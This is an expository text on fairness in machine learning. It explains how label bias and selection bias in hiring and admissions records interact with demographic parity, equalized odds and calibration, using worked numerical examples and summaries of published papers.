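### True traits, observed features and decisions

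*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes decision-making as a chain of three "spaces". Each space has one point per person and a measure of the distance between points.

- The construct space contains the traits on which the decision-maker would ideally base the decision, such as an applicant's knowledge of a job.
- The observed space contains what the decision-maker can record, such as years of experience in a similar job.
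- The decision space contains the results, such as predicted productivity or a yes or no.

Nobody can see the construct space. A college that wants to admit people with "grit", meaning perseverance towards a goal, has to rely on something like a questionnaire, and the score may depend on much besides grit. To describe how far the records depart from the truth, Friedler and colleagues compare distances. The distortion is the smallest number ρ for which

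|true distance between i and j − observed distance between i and j| ≤ ρ, for every pair i and j

If ρ is close to zero, people who are alike in their true traits also look alike in the data. Friedler and colleagues call the assumption that ρ is very small, say 0.01, "what you see is what you get". An admissions office makes this assumption if it believes that some combination of test scores and school grades ranks applicants correctly by ability.

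The alternative is a worldview they call structural bias, on which measurement distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them. The employer's test from the previous section, on which coaching adds five points to the score of everyone in A, is a simple case. Two people from A who are three points apart in ability remain three points apart in the data, but two equally able people from different groups end up five points apart. Friedler and colleagues measure this with a ratio they call group skew:

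group skew = distortion between groups ÷ distortion within groups

They calculate the numerator by treating each group as a single point. The distance between two groups is the smallest average distance that members of one would have to move for its distribution to match the other's. In the coaching example, the distortion within groups is zero, so the ratio is undefined. For such cases, they add a little random noise to every point. Their real-world example is the verbal section of the SAT, a US college admissions test. Researchers found that its questions functioned differently for African-American test-takers, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of that group's ability.

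Knowing that a test is distorted isn't enough to work out people's true traits, so people who hold the structural bias worldview usually also assume that all groups have nearly the same distribution of true traits. Friedler and colleagues call this assumption "we're all equal". It can mean that the groups really are equal and any gap in the data is an error. It can also mean that the groups may differ, but the decision-maker should treat them as equal because the differences come from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. The mathematics is the same for both readings, but evidence could refute only the first.

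The choice also depends on which point in a person's life matters for the decision. A college might want the applicants who are best prepared now, those with the most potential at birth, or a class that makes up for unequal backgrounds. A college that wants the best-prepared applicants could accept the records as they are or correct them for culturally slanted questions. A college that wants to make up for unequal backgrounds has to assume equality, whatever the records show. Friedler and colleagues take this idea about timing from the economist John Roemer, who argued that people should be held responsible for their choices and effort but not for the circumstances of their birth.

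*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the two assumptions contradict each other once the data show a gap. If the groups are equal, records that show a gap between them cannot be accurate. However, both assumptions can be false. If B actually has 400 qualified applicants, for example, the groups differ and the records exaggerate the difference. Friedler and colleagues' definition of structural bias allows for this because it doesn't require the groups to be equal.

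A weakness of the three-space model is that it has no separate place for errors in the label. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) presents a four-space version that separates the true outcome, such as success at college, from the recorded stand-in, such as the average grade. It also stresses that the true spaces are unknowable, so any claim about group skew between the truth and the data rests on assumption. Those assumptions may still have consequences that someone can check in the records.

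### A fair world behind biased data

In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) work out the consequences of label bias and selection bias. They imagine a fair world that people can observe only through biased data. The best model is then the one that is most accurate about the fair world, even if its predictions don't match the records. Many researchers instead treat fairness as a restriction that makes a model somewhat less accurate.

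Using this framework requires two assumptions, one about the fair world and one about the process that distorted it. They consider two possible fair worlds:

- Equal base rates: the positive outcome is equally common in every group (Y ⊥ G).
- Equal chances given features: people with the same features have the same chance of the positive outcome, whatever their group (Y ⊥ G, given X).

Favier and colleagues confusingly call the second of these "We're All Equal". Friedler and colleagues use that phrase to mean that the groups have the same distribution of true traits, which is much closer to equal base rates. In Favier and colleagues' version, the groups can differ a great deal. If fewer people in B have a relevant qualification, fewer of them will have the positive outcome, and this counts as fair.

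In their model of label bias, the features are correct but some labels have flipped. Let v be the share of people with the positive outcome whom the records show as negative, and u the share of people with the negative outcome whom the records show as positive. Both can differ between groups, but within a group they don't depend on a person's features. Then, for people with features x in group g,

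P(L = 1 | x, g) = (1 − v) × P(Y = 1 | x, g) + u × P(Y = 0 | x, g)

Their example is a US health algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as the label for how ill the patient was.

In their model of selection bias, the labels are correct but some people are missing. Whether the data include someone depends only on the person's group and outcome. The effect is simplest in terms of odds, the number of people with the positive outcome divided by the number without it:

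odds in the data = δ × odds in the fair world

Here δ is the chance that a person with the positive outcome is included in the data, divided by the same chance for a person with the negative outcome. If the data include everyone with the negative outcome and half of those with the positive one, δ is 0.5 and the odds of the positive outcome in the data are half the true odds.

Favier and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection bias may have contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The authority's model rated people of non-Dutch nationality as a higher risk. Its training data relied heavily on tips from the public, and people may have been quicker to report a foreigner than a Dutch person for the same thing. Dutch fraudsters would then have been missing from the data.

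### Testing the assumptions against the data

Each combination of a fair world and a biasing process limits what the records can look like. Favier and colleagues illustrate this with two small invented datasets, D_a and D_b. Both give people's sex, highest degree and a positive or negative label, which might stand for suitability for a job. The table shows how many people have the positive label.

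| Degree | D_a, men | D_a, women | D_b, men | D_b, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 | 50 of 90 | 40 of 90 |

**Label bias and equal base rates.** Suppose men and women are equally likely to be suitable, and flipped labels produced the gap. For each group, the records then confine the true base rate to an interval:

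- lower end: 1 − P(L = 0 | g) ÷ (highest value of P(L = 0 | x, g) for any x)
- upper end: P(L = 1 | g) ÷ (highest value of P(L = 1 | x, g) for any x)

The upper end of the range follows from the share of suitable people who have a positive label, 1 − v. No degree can have a higher rate of positive labels than this, so 1 − v is at least as large as the highest rate in the table. If the true base rate is p, suitable people with positive labels make up p(1 − v) of the group, which is at least p times that highest rate. This share can't exceed the group's overall rate of positive labels, so p is at most the overall rate divided by the highest rate in the table. The same argument for negative labels gives the lower end.

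Among the men in D_a, everyone with a doctorate has a positive label and everyone with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one. This rules out flipped labels, so the interval shrinks to a single value, the recorded rate of 45/63 = 5/7. Among the women, the highest rate of positive labels is 2/3, so the upper end is 10/37 ÷ 2/3 = 15/37. The highest rate of negative labels is 1, so the lower end is 1 − 27/37 = 10/37. The women's base rate is therefore between 27% and 41%. The men's is 71%, which is outside that range, so label bias acting on a world with equal base rates could not have produced D_a.

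The argument assumes that in each group a suitable person is more likely than an unsuitable one to have a positive label. Without this assumption, D_a could pass only if the records reversed every man's label, or if they showed every suitable woman as unsuitable and about 95% of unsuitable women as suitable. Both cases are implausible enough to ignore in most settings.

For D_b, the intervals are [1/3, 5/6] for men and [1/6, 2/3] for women. They overlap between 1/3 and 2/3, so label bias with equal base rates is a possible explanation. But the test doesn't determine where in that range the shared base rate would lie.

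**Label bias and equal chances given features.** Here the two groups have the same true rate at each degree, and flipping labels only multiplies a rate by one constant and adds another, so plotting the men's recorded rates against the women's must give points on a straight line. The points for D_a do lie on a line, because the women's rate at each degree is two thirds of the men's. The women's and men's rates are 0 and 0, 1/2 and 3/4, and 2/3 and 1. A simple explanation is that someone recorded a third of the suitable women as unsuitable. Correcting this would raise the number of suitable women from 10 to 15 of 37, or 41%, which is still far below the men's 71% because fewer of the women have higher degrees. The points for D_b don't lie on a line, because men and women have the same rates at two degrees but not at the third.

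**Selection bias and equal base rates.** Every dataset in which both groups have some positive and some negative labels passes this test, because some pattern of missing people can always explain the gap between the groups. In D_a, the odds of being labelled suitable are 45 to 18 for men and 10 to 27 for women. If the data include all of the men and all of the unsuitable women, then missing about 85% of the suitable women would explain the gap.

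**Selection bias and equal chances given features.** Selection multiplies the odds of a positive label in each group by a constant, so the men's odds must be the same multiple of the women's at every degree. In D_a, the men's odds at master's level are 3 (24 to 8) and the women's are 1, so the men's are three times the women's. At doctorate level, the women's odds are 2, but the men's are infinite because no man there has a negative label. D_a therefore fails this condition, and so does D_b.

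| Assumed fair world | Label bias | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates | D_a fails, D_b passes | Both pass |
| Equal chances given features | D_a passes, D_b fails | Both fail |

This leaves two possible explanations for each dataset. For D_a, either the labels are wrong for a third of the suitable women, or the labels are right and most of the suitable women are missing from the data.

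These verdicts treat the recorded rates as exact, but data on 100 people can only estimate them roughly. If the men's true odds at doctorate level were 6 to 1, D_a would pass the last test, and 21 positive labels out of 21 would still occur about 4% of the time. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that the tests need complete knowledge of the recorded rates and that real biases may also depend on people's features. For example, an assessor who underrates only women with foreign degrees would violate the assumptions of the label bias model.

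### A fair model can still show a gap

Selection bias can also cause the truly fair model to show a demographic parity gap when tested on the biased data, even if the fair world has equal base rates. Favier and colleagues consider this their most important result.

The hiring example can show why. Suppose the employer's classifier selects everyone with a trade certificate and rejects everyone else. In both groups, half of the potential applicants have the certificate. The share who are qualified is 80% among those with the certificate and 20% among those without it. Everyone in group A applies. Group B has 1,400 potential applicants, 700 of them qualified. All 700 unqualified ones apply, but only 300 of the qualified ones do, perhaps because the others have heard that the employer treats people like them badly.

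| Group B | All potential applicants | Actual applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, with certificate | 560 | 240 |
| Qualified, without certificate | 140 | 60 |
| Unqualified, with certificate | 140 | 140 |
| Unqualified, without certificate | 560 | 560 |
| Share with certificate | 50% | 38% |

The right-hand column has the same four numbers as the running example. Across all potential applicants, the classifier would select 50% of each group. Among those who applied, it selects 50% of A and 38% of B, because the qualified people who stayed away mostly had certificates. Favier and colleagues measure the gap in average predicted chances rather than in decisions. Here that gap is about 7 points, with averages of 50% in A and 43% in B.

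To equalize selection rates, an employer who saw the 12-point gap would have to select 120 people without certificates from B or reject 120 people with certificates from A. Either change would take the classifier further from the fair one. The theorem guarantees a gap of this kind when selection into the data leaves out people with the positive outcome in one group but not the other, and the features help predict the outcome. Label bias doesn't have this effect because it leaves the mix of people in the data unchanged, so a model whose average predictions are equal across groups in the fair world also has equal averages in the data.

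Favier and colleagues use this to explain an earlier simulation by Wick and colleagues, who added bias to fair artificial data. Models trained to minimize the demographic parity gap on the biased data came close to the fair model under label bias but overshot it under selection bias. A model trained with the gap measured on a separate, unbiased sample did not overshoot.

Favier and colleagues' experiments on artificial data gave the theory mixed support. As predicted, adversarial debiasing, which reduces disparity during training, performed best under label bias and struggled under selection bias. The researchers expected the opposite pattern from reweighing, which gives each record a weight so that label and group become independent, and which in effect assumes that selection bias has occurred. Reweighing did poorly under label bias, as expected, but also did worse than expected under selection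 bias. They had no theoretical explanation for this and suspected that random forests, the type of classifier they used, respond weakly to weights.

### What a practitioner can check

The tests suggest some rough checks on real data. One is to compare how confident a model's predictions are for each group. Flipped labels limit how certain a model can be, so if it is often nearly certain about men but rarely about women, the women's labels may be unreliable, or the features may be less informative about women. Another is to switch each person's recorded group and compare the model's scores before and after. If people with the same features have equal chances in both groups, label bias should put the pairs of scores close to a straight line, while selection bias should make the odds in each pair differ by a constant factor.

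Such checks can rule out some explanations, but they will often leave several. With the certificate as the only feature, the employer's records pass all four tests. They pass the straight-line test because any two points lie on a line. The table gives one possible history for each explanation, along with the case in which the records are accurate and complete. The last column shows how many would really be qualified out of every 100 applicants from B whom the assessors recorded as unqualified.

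| Explanation | What happened | True base rates, A and B | Qualified people per 100 recorded as unqualified in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias, equal base rates | Assessors passed 9% of the unqualified people in A and failed 33% of the qualified people in B | 45% and 45% | 21 |
| Label bias, equal chances given the certificate | Assessors passed 9% of the unqualified people in A and failed 19% of the qualified people in B | 45% and 37% | 10 |
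| Selection bias, either fair world | 400 of the 700 qualified people in B did not apply | 50% and 50% | 0 |
| No distortion | The records are right, and no one is missing | 50% and 30% | 0 |

The right correction depends on which of these is true. Favier and colleagues note that recovering fair scores from biased ones never changes how people rank within their group, so any correction amounts to choosing a separate threshold for each group. The data alone don't determine those thresholds, because each possible history implies different ones.

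Outside information can partly settle which explanation is right. Suresh and Guttag advise being especially suspicious of measurement bias when labels record human decisions, such as ratings or diagnoses. The employer could ask new assessors to re-examine 100 randomly chosen applicants from B who were recorded as unqualified. Finding about 20 qualified people would suggest the first explanation, finding about 10 would suggest the second, and finding none would suggest that the labels are sound. This works only if the new assessors don't share the old ones' prejudices. To find out whether qualified people stayed away, the employer would need data beyond its own files, such as how many people in B hold the relevant qualifications and how many of them applied.

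Label bias and selection bias can also occur together, which the four tests don't cover. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar et al., 2022) describes a university that wants to admit the students with the most potential. It can't observe potential, so it uses grades, which may understate the potential of students who face discrimination. It also sees university grades only for the students it admitted. One remedy the paper discusses is to give every applicant at least a small chance of admission, so that the university learns about the kinds of people it would otherwise always reject. The drawback is that it will sometimes admit a weaker applicant over a stronger one.

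If the records are accurate and complete, the employer still has to decide how to interpret the 500 and the 300. Recognizing historical bias requires knowing how a field has treated different groups over time, so the employer would have to look into how B's schools came to be worse. Even a full account of that history would not settle whether to treat the groups as equal in Friedler and colleagues' second sense, because that depends on who should bear the burden of bad schools.

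## Matching a definition to the bias it can correct

A fair classifier can look unfair when tested on biased data. The fairness definitions it appears to fail depend on the type of bias, so researchers can use the pattern of failures to match definitions to biases.

In the certificate example, half of each group has a trade certificate, and 80% of people with it and 20% of people without it are qualified. Half of each group is therefore qualified. The employer's classifier uses the shares 0.8 and 0.2 as scores and selects the high scorers, so it selects 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified people in both A and B. On accurate data, it would meet demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration at once.

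Now keep the data on A accurate and distort the data on B in one of three ways.

- Label bias: B has 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified. Assessors record 200 of the qualified ones as unqualified, paying no attention to who has a certificate.
- Selection on the outcome: as before, all 700 of B's unqualified potential applicants apply, but only 300 of the 700 qualified ones do.
- Selection on features: B has 1,600 potential applicants. All 800 people without a certificate apply, but only 200 of the 800 with one do, perhaps because they have better offers elsewhere.

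| | Group A | B, label bias | B, selection on the outcome | B, selection on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as qualified, selected | 400 | 240 | 240 | 160 |
| Recorded as qualified, rejected | 100 | 60 | 60 | 160 |
| Recorded as unqualified, selected | 100 | 260 | 140 | 40 |
| Recorded as unqualified, rejected | 400 | 440 | 560 | 640 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 38% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
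| False positive rate | 20% | 37% | 20% | 6% |
| Share of the selected who are qualified | 80% | 48% | 63% | 80% |
| Share of the rejected who are unqualified | 80% | 88% | 90% | 80% |

Label bias leaves B's selection rate at 50% because, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes, demographic parity doesn't depend on the labels. The true positive rate also stays at 80%. The assessors' only mistakes were recording qualified people as unqualified, so the 300 people they recorded as qualified are a representative sample of the 500 who were. The false positive rate rises to 37% because 160 qualified people whom the classifier correctly selected now count as false positives.

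Selection on the outcome doesn't change either error rate, because the applicants are a representative sample of B's qualified people and of its unqualified people. Selection on features keeps the share of qualified people at each score the same, so 80% of high scorers are still qualified, but it lowers the true positive rate to 50%. Everyone who stayed away had a certificate, and half of the qualified people who did apply have none. The classifier misses that half of the qualified applicants.

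An employer who enforces the wrong definition can make a fair classifier much worse. Under selection on features, the employer would have to select 480 people from B who have no certificates to bring the true positive rate back to 80%, and 384 of them would be unqualified.

The numbers in the column for selection on the outcome match the original running example, but they could also come from accurate records of a real difference in base rates. Equalized odds holds in both cases, so the employer can't use it to tell whether the gap in qualifications is real.

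### Three causal graphs

The pattern in the table is one case of a general result. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) asked when counterfactual fairness, which nobody can observe directly, is equivalent to a group definition that analysts can compute from records.

They separate the part of a person's features that group membership influences from the part that it doesn't, called W here. A counterfactually fair prediction can depend only on W, which in the example is the certificate. Whether such a prediction meets a group definition then depends on how W, the group and the recorded label are related in the data. Each kind of distortion relates them differently, and in these graphs an arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

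- Label bias: W → true outcome → recorded label ← group
- Selection on the outcome: W → outcome → presence in the data ← group
- Selection on features: outcome ← W → presence in the data ← group

In their example of label bias, which they call measurement error, a person's race affects whether a crime is reported and prosecuted, but not whether the person commits it. For selection on the outcome, they imagine a dataset of lab tests. People with a disease are more likely to have lab work done, and so are richer people, so both disease and wealth affect who appears in the data. (Here the disease influences the test result, so the arrow between W and the outcome points the other way, but this doesn't affect the argument.) For selection on features, they imagine a bank whose data cover only people who chose to deal with it, a choice that depended on their finances and their group.

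W and the group are statistically related if an open path connects them. A path is closed at any point where two arrows meet head to head, because two causes of the same thing can be unrelated. Looking only at cases with the same value of that common effect opens the path. Under label bias, for example, certificates and group are unrelated among all applicants, but among applicants recorded as unqualified, certificate holders come mostly from B (260 against 100), because the assessors marked down qualified people in B. Holding fixed a variable in the middle of a chain closes the path. Since an analyst sees only people who are in the data, paths whose arrows meet at "presence in the data" are always open at that point.

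Anthis and Veitch use these rules to state when each definition is equivalent to counterfactual fairness:

- Demographic parity: no open path connects W and the group.
- Equalized odds: every path between W and the group is either closed by something other than the recorded label, or open and passes through the recorded label.
- Calibration: every path between the recorded label and the group is either closed by something other than W, or open and passes through W.

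(Their version of calibration applies to yes-or-no decisions, which makes it the same as sufficiency.)

Under label bias, the only path between W and the group is closed at the recorded label, so demographic parity matches counterfactual fairness. Equalized odds compares people with the same recorded label, which opens the path, so a counterfactually fair classifier will generally fail it. Under selection on the outcome, the open path between W and the group passes through the outcome. Comparing people with the same outcome closes it, so equalized odds is the match. Under selection on features, the path from the outcome to the group passes through W, so calibration is the match.

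A biased feature is not by itself a reason to choose one of these definitions over the others. In the earlier example, coaching adds five points to every test score in group A. If the groups are equally able, the labels are correct and nobody is missing from the data, then no path connects underlying ability with group. All three conditions therefore hold, and a classifier that corrects for the coaching will satisfy all three definitions.

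Like Favier and colleagues, Anthis and Veitch judge accuracy on the undistorted population. Under selection on features, the counterfactually fair predictor that is most accurate on the distorted data is also the most accurate of all predictors on undistorted data. The same is true under selection on the outcome if selection leaves the overall share of positive outcomes unchanged. The employer's case does not meet this condition, because 50% of its potential applicants are qualified but only 40% of its actual applicants are. Anthis and Veitch give no such guarantee for label bias, because the result depends on how the errors arose.

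### A test on census data

Anthis and Veitch tested the equivalences on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records used to predict income. They randomly assigned each record to one of two invented groups. In one group, they changed the recorded race to "Other" with 80% probability, so that group membership influenced a feature. They then distorted that group's data in each of the three ways and trained a model on each version.

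Each counterfactually fair prediction is the average of the model's two predictions for a person, one as a member of each group, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. The table gives the gap between the groups in percentage points.

| Distortion | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | less than 0.1 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection on the outcome | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
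| Selection on features | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each row, the gap is close to zero only for the definition prescribed by the theory. The other gaps are large enough that an auditor using the wrong definition would have judged a fair model unfair.

The gains in accuracy were smaller. Under label bias, the fair predictor classified 82.0% of undistorted cases correctly, against 80.3% for an ordinary model that used group as an input. A model trained on undistorted data reached 86.7%, so the fair predictor did not recover most of the lost accuracy. Under selection on the outcome, the fair predictor gained about one percentage point over the ordinary model and matched the one trained on undistorted data. Under selection on features, all the models scored about 87%.

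The experiment tests the mathematics more than its usefulness in practice, because Anthis and Veitch built the assumptions into the data. Their invented group can't affect anyone's income, though a real one often does.

### What the equivalences assume

The main assumption is that the association between group and label is "purely spurious", meaning that, given a person's group and W, the features carry no further information about the label. The assumption fails if B's schools teach less of the arithmetic the job requires, because group then influences a skill that affects job performance. Anthis and Veitch list the exclusion of such cases as a limitation. Their results therefore cover distorted records of similar groups, but not accurate records of unequal schooling.

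They also assume faithfulness, meaning that no causal effects cancel out exactly. An employer could violate this by selecting members of group A who have a certificate and members of group B who don't. If half of each group has a certificate, the employer selects half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other group. Group membership has opposite effects on applicants with and without certificates, and these effects cancel out in the overall selection rates.

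Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption about a classifier that nobody has adjusted. It seems much less safe once a developer has trained a model to close the gap in selection rates, because training can close the gap by making effects cancel each other out. If the causal graph is right, a gap under the matching group definition is therefore evidence that the model is unfair, but closing the gap may not have made the model fair.

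Researchers disagree about how far demographic parity can substitute for counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva accepts the first claim for the simplest kind of causal model but rejects the second in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

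Silva's counterexample starts from a common correction. Suppose the employer converts each test result to a standardized score:

standardized score = (result − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If results follow a bell curve in each group, scores standardized within each group have the same distribution, so any pass mark selects an equal share of both groups. Counterfactual fairness also requires that each person would have the same standardized score in either group. Let ρ be the correlation between people's results as members of A and as members of B. Someone with a standardized score of x in B would have an expected standardized score of ρx in A, with a variance of 1 − ρ². The two scores match for everyone only if ρ is 1, as when coaching adds five points for every pupil. If coaching helps some pupils more than others, standardizing scores can equalize selection rates and still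 misjudge individuals.

Nobody can measure ρ, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups. Silva points out that even an experiment couldn't reveal it. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which introduced the definition, had already shown that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity when the hidden causes it uses can be worked out from a person's group and features. They can be worked out this way from the equation for the coached test, but that equation is an assumption about how coaching works.

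Demographic parity is still useful for refuting a claim of counterfactual fairness. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, in the Berkeley admissions example, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if there is no confounding (no hidden common cause). Under that assumption, a gap between men's and women's overall admission rates rules out counterfactual fairness, but not the path-specific version that treats department as the applicant's own choice.

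### Training a model on biased data

A developer with biased data wants to know whether a fair classifier passes a check, and also whether enforcing a definition during training will produce that classifier. Blum and Stangl (2019) studied the second question in *Recovering from Biased Data*, for a developer who cares only about accuracy on the true population.

In the label bias example, 80% of people in B with a certificate are qualified, but only 48% are recorded as qualified. A program that minimizes recorded errors will therefore reject everyone in B.

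| Rule | Errors in A | Recorded errors in B | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select certificate holders from A and nobody from B | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Select certificate holders from both groups | 200 | 320 | 520 |
| Select nobody | 500 | 300 | 800 |

Rejecting everyone in B produces 20 fewer recorded errors than selecting certificate holders, but 300 more actual errors. It wrongly rejects all 500 qualified people in B, while selecting certificate holders gets only 200 people in B wrong.

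Equal opportunity prevents this. A rule that selects 80% of recorded-qualified people in A and none in B violates it, so the program can reject all of B only if it also rejects the recorded-qualified people in A. That would raise the recorded total to 800, so the program uses the fair rule instead.

A constraint can fail in two ways, according to Blum and Stangl. The fair classifier may violate the constraint when the developer checks it on the biased data, or some other classifier may satisfy the constraint and look more accurate. In their model, the best classifier for each group selects the same share of people and has the same error rate, e, spread evenly over the group. The groups therefore have equal base rates. Bias affects only B. Its qualified people stay in the data with probability β₊ and its unqualified people with probability β₋, and assessors then record a share v of the remaining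 qualified people as unqualified. If r is B's share of the population, training with equal opportunity recovers the best classifier when both of these are true:

- (1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)β₊(1 − 2v) − eβ₋] > 0
- (1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)β₋ − eβ₊(1 − 2v)] > 0

The first inequality means that the best classifier makes fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone, and the second means that it makes fewer than accepting everyone. If B is no more than a quarter of the population and e is below one third, both hold however severe the bias is, as long as some qualified people in B remain in the data with correct labels. This is because rejecting or accepting everyone produces many recorded errors when group A is large.

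With label bias alone, the second inequality always holds and the first reduces to 2rv(1 − e) < 1 − 2e. In the example, r is 0.5 and e is 0.2, so training succeeds as long as the assessors fail fewer than 75% of the qualified people in B, and they failed 40%. Above 75%, equal opportunity would lead the program to reject everyone in both groups.

Blum and Stangl found that equalized odds also works when the data omits people in B at rates that depend on their outcome, but not when labels are wrong. If assessors wrongly labeled some qualified people in B as unqualified, those people count as false positives when a perfect classifier accepts them. The classifier then has a false positive rate of zero in A but above zero in B, so equalized odds rules it out.

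They also studied reweighting, which gives more weight to people recorded as qualified in B until the base rates match. This works when the data has only label bias or only missing people, but can fail when it has both. Suppose 60 of 240 people in B are qualified, the same quarter as in A. Two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the data, leaving 60 of them, and assessors wrongly record 30 of the 60 qualified people as unqualified. The records then show 30 qualified people out of 120, which is still a quarter. Reweighting changes nothing, although half of the qualified people have the wrong label. Equal base rates in the records are therefore weak evidence that the records are unbiased.

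*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) models the bias directly, so that the program learns from biased data to predict the unbiased label. This avoids having to find a constraint that happens to undo the bias, but the developer must describe how the bias arose. Blum and Stangl raise the same concern about reweighting, since the right weights depend on the exact form of the bias.

### How far the recovery result extends

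Real data rarely look like the certificate example, where every applicant has either an 80% or a 20% chance of being qualified. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show why this matters. They begin by calculating how the bias changes a person's recorded chance of being qualified. If a person in B has a true chance of q,

recorded chance = (1 − v)q ÷ [(1 − c)q + c], where c = β₋ ÷ β₊

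For certificate holders, q is 0.8. Label bias alone lowers this to 0.48, and selection on the outcome lowers it to 0.63, as in the first table. The formula changes everyone's chances but keeps people in the same order within the group, much as Favier and colleagues found. The most accurate classifier that meets equal opportunity then uses two thresholds, one for each group.

Recovery is easy in the example because nobody's true chance lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Any threshold in that gap gives the same decisions, so the bias can move the threshold within the gap without changing them. Sharma and Deshpande show that the result still holds if people's chances vary, as long as the gap remains and base rates are equal. They also prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient when the error rate is the same for everyone.

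When there is no gap, one option is for the classifier to leave decisions about people in the middle range to a human. The constraint then recovers the right decisions for everyone else, if those decisions satisfied equal opportunity in the undistorted data. But the middle range may contain many of the people for whom a fair decision matters most.

The other way is to assume that small changes in the data would not alter which classifier is best. The proof then requires qualified and unqualified people in B to stay in the data at nearly the same rate. If the tolerance is 5%, the two rates may differ by at most 5%. In the example of selection on the outcome, unqualified people are 2.3 times as likely to apply, which is far outside that range.

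Sharma and Deshpande also consider bias that occurs at several stages. Suppose the employer records a person as qualified only if three assessors in turn agree, and each one fails 40% of the qualified people in B who reach that stage. Only 22% of the qualified people in B would be labeled correctly. The 78% mislabeled would exceed the 75% limit, so a constraint that corrects for one such assessor would fail with three.

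### Why the two papers disagree about label bias

Anthis and Veitch match label bias with demographic parity, while Blum and Stangl recommend equal opportunity and call demographic parity inadequate. Much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about the errors.

In Blum and Stangl's model, assessors mark qualified people down but never mark unqualified people up. This is why the true positive rate survives. Suppose the assessors also passed 100 of the 500 unqualified people in B. The records would list 400 people as qualified, of whom the fair classifier selects 260, so its recorded true positive rate would be 65% rather than 80%. Sharma and Deshpande give the general formula:

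recorded true positive rate = (share of recorded-qualified people who are qualified) × (true positive rate) + (share who are not) × (false positive rate)

In this case it gives 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. Anthis and Veitch's graph shows that group influences the label, but not the direction of the influence, so it doesn't distinguish the special case in which equal opportunity works. One-way errors are in effect an exception to faithfulness, because comparing people recorded as qualified would normally create a relationship between W and group, and here it doesn't.

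Blum and Stangl's case against demographic parity is weaker for label bias than their summary suggests. Their worked counterexample involves people missing from the data. If half of each group is qualified and half of B's qualified people are missing, a perfect classifier selects 50% of A and one third of B. For label bias, they say only that demographic parity has similar limitations, but wrong labels leave the fair classifier's selection rates equal, as in the first table.

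Sharma and Deshpande's theorem gives conditions under which training with demographic parity recovers the best classifier. When label bias is the only bias, these conditions reduce to the same inequalities as for equal opportunity, so the two definitions do equally well. But the theorem is not reliable when people are missing from the data. Its proof assumes that the distortion leaves selection rates unchanged, and its inequalities hold in Blum and Stangl's counterexample even though demographic parity fails there.

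The choice between the two definitions therefore depends on what else is wrong with the records. In the table, the fair classifier selects 50% of group A and has a true positive rate of 80% for that group. It satisfies a definition if the corresponding figure for group B is the same.

| Label bias in B | Recorded selection rate in B | Recorded true positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors fail 200 of 500 qualified people | 50% | 80% |
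| They also pass 100 of 500 unqualified people | 50% | 65% |
| They fail 200 of 500 qualified people, all with certificates | 50% | 67% |
| They fail 100 of 300 qualified applicants, and another 400 qualified people never applied | 38% | 80% |
| Only 400 of 1,000 people in B are qualified, and assessors fail 160 of them | 44% | 80% |

Demographic parity can correct any pattern of label errors, but only if the data is complete and the groups have equal base rates. Equal opportunity can still work when people are missing from the data and base rates differ, provided the label errors all go in one direction and don't depend on people's features. An employer who suspects label bias should therefore find out what kind of errors the assessors made before choosing a definition. Re-examining some people recorded as qualified would show whether assessors also passed unqualified people, and comparing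 the errors for people with and without certificates would show whether they depended on features.

### When the records are accurate

None of this helps if the figures of 500 and 300 are correct and B's schools were worse. In that case, there is no undistorted dataset for a fairness constraint to recover. The employer still has to decide whether its hiring should reflect the effects of those schools.

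Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, sort fairness definitions by how they treat such inequality. Bias-preserving definitions require similar error rates across groups, taking past outcomes as the standard. Bias-transforming definitions require matching decision rates, and they don't "accept social bias as a given or neutral starting point" (quoted in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, 2023). Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell class 13 of 20 common definitions as bias-preserving and seven as bias-transforming, according to *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022).

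The employer's classifier, for example, meets equalized odds, which is bias-preserving, despite its 12-point gap in selection rates.

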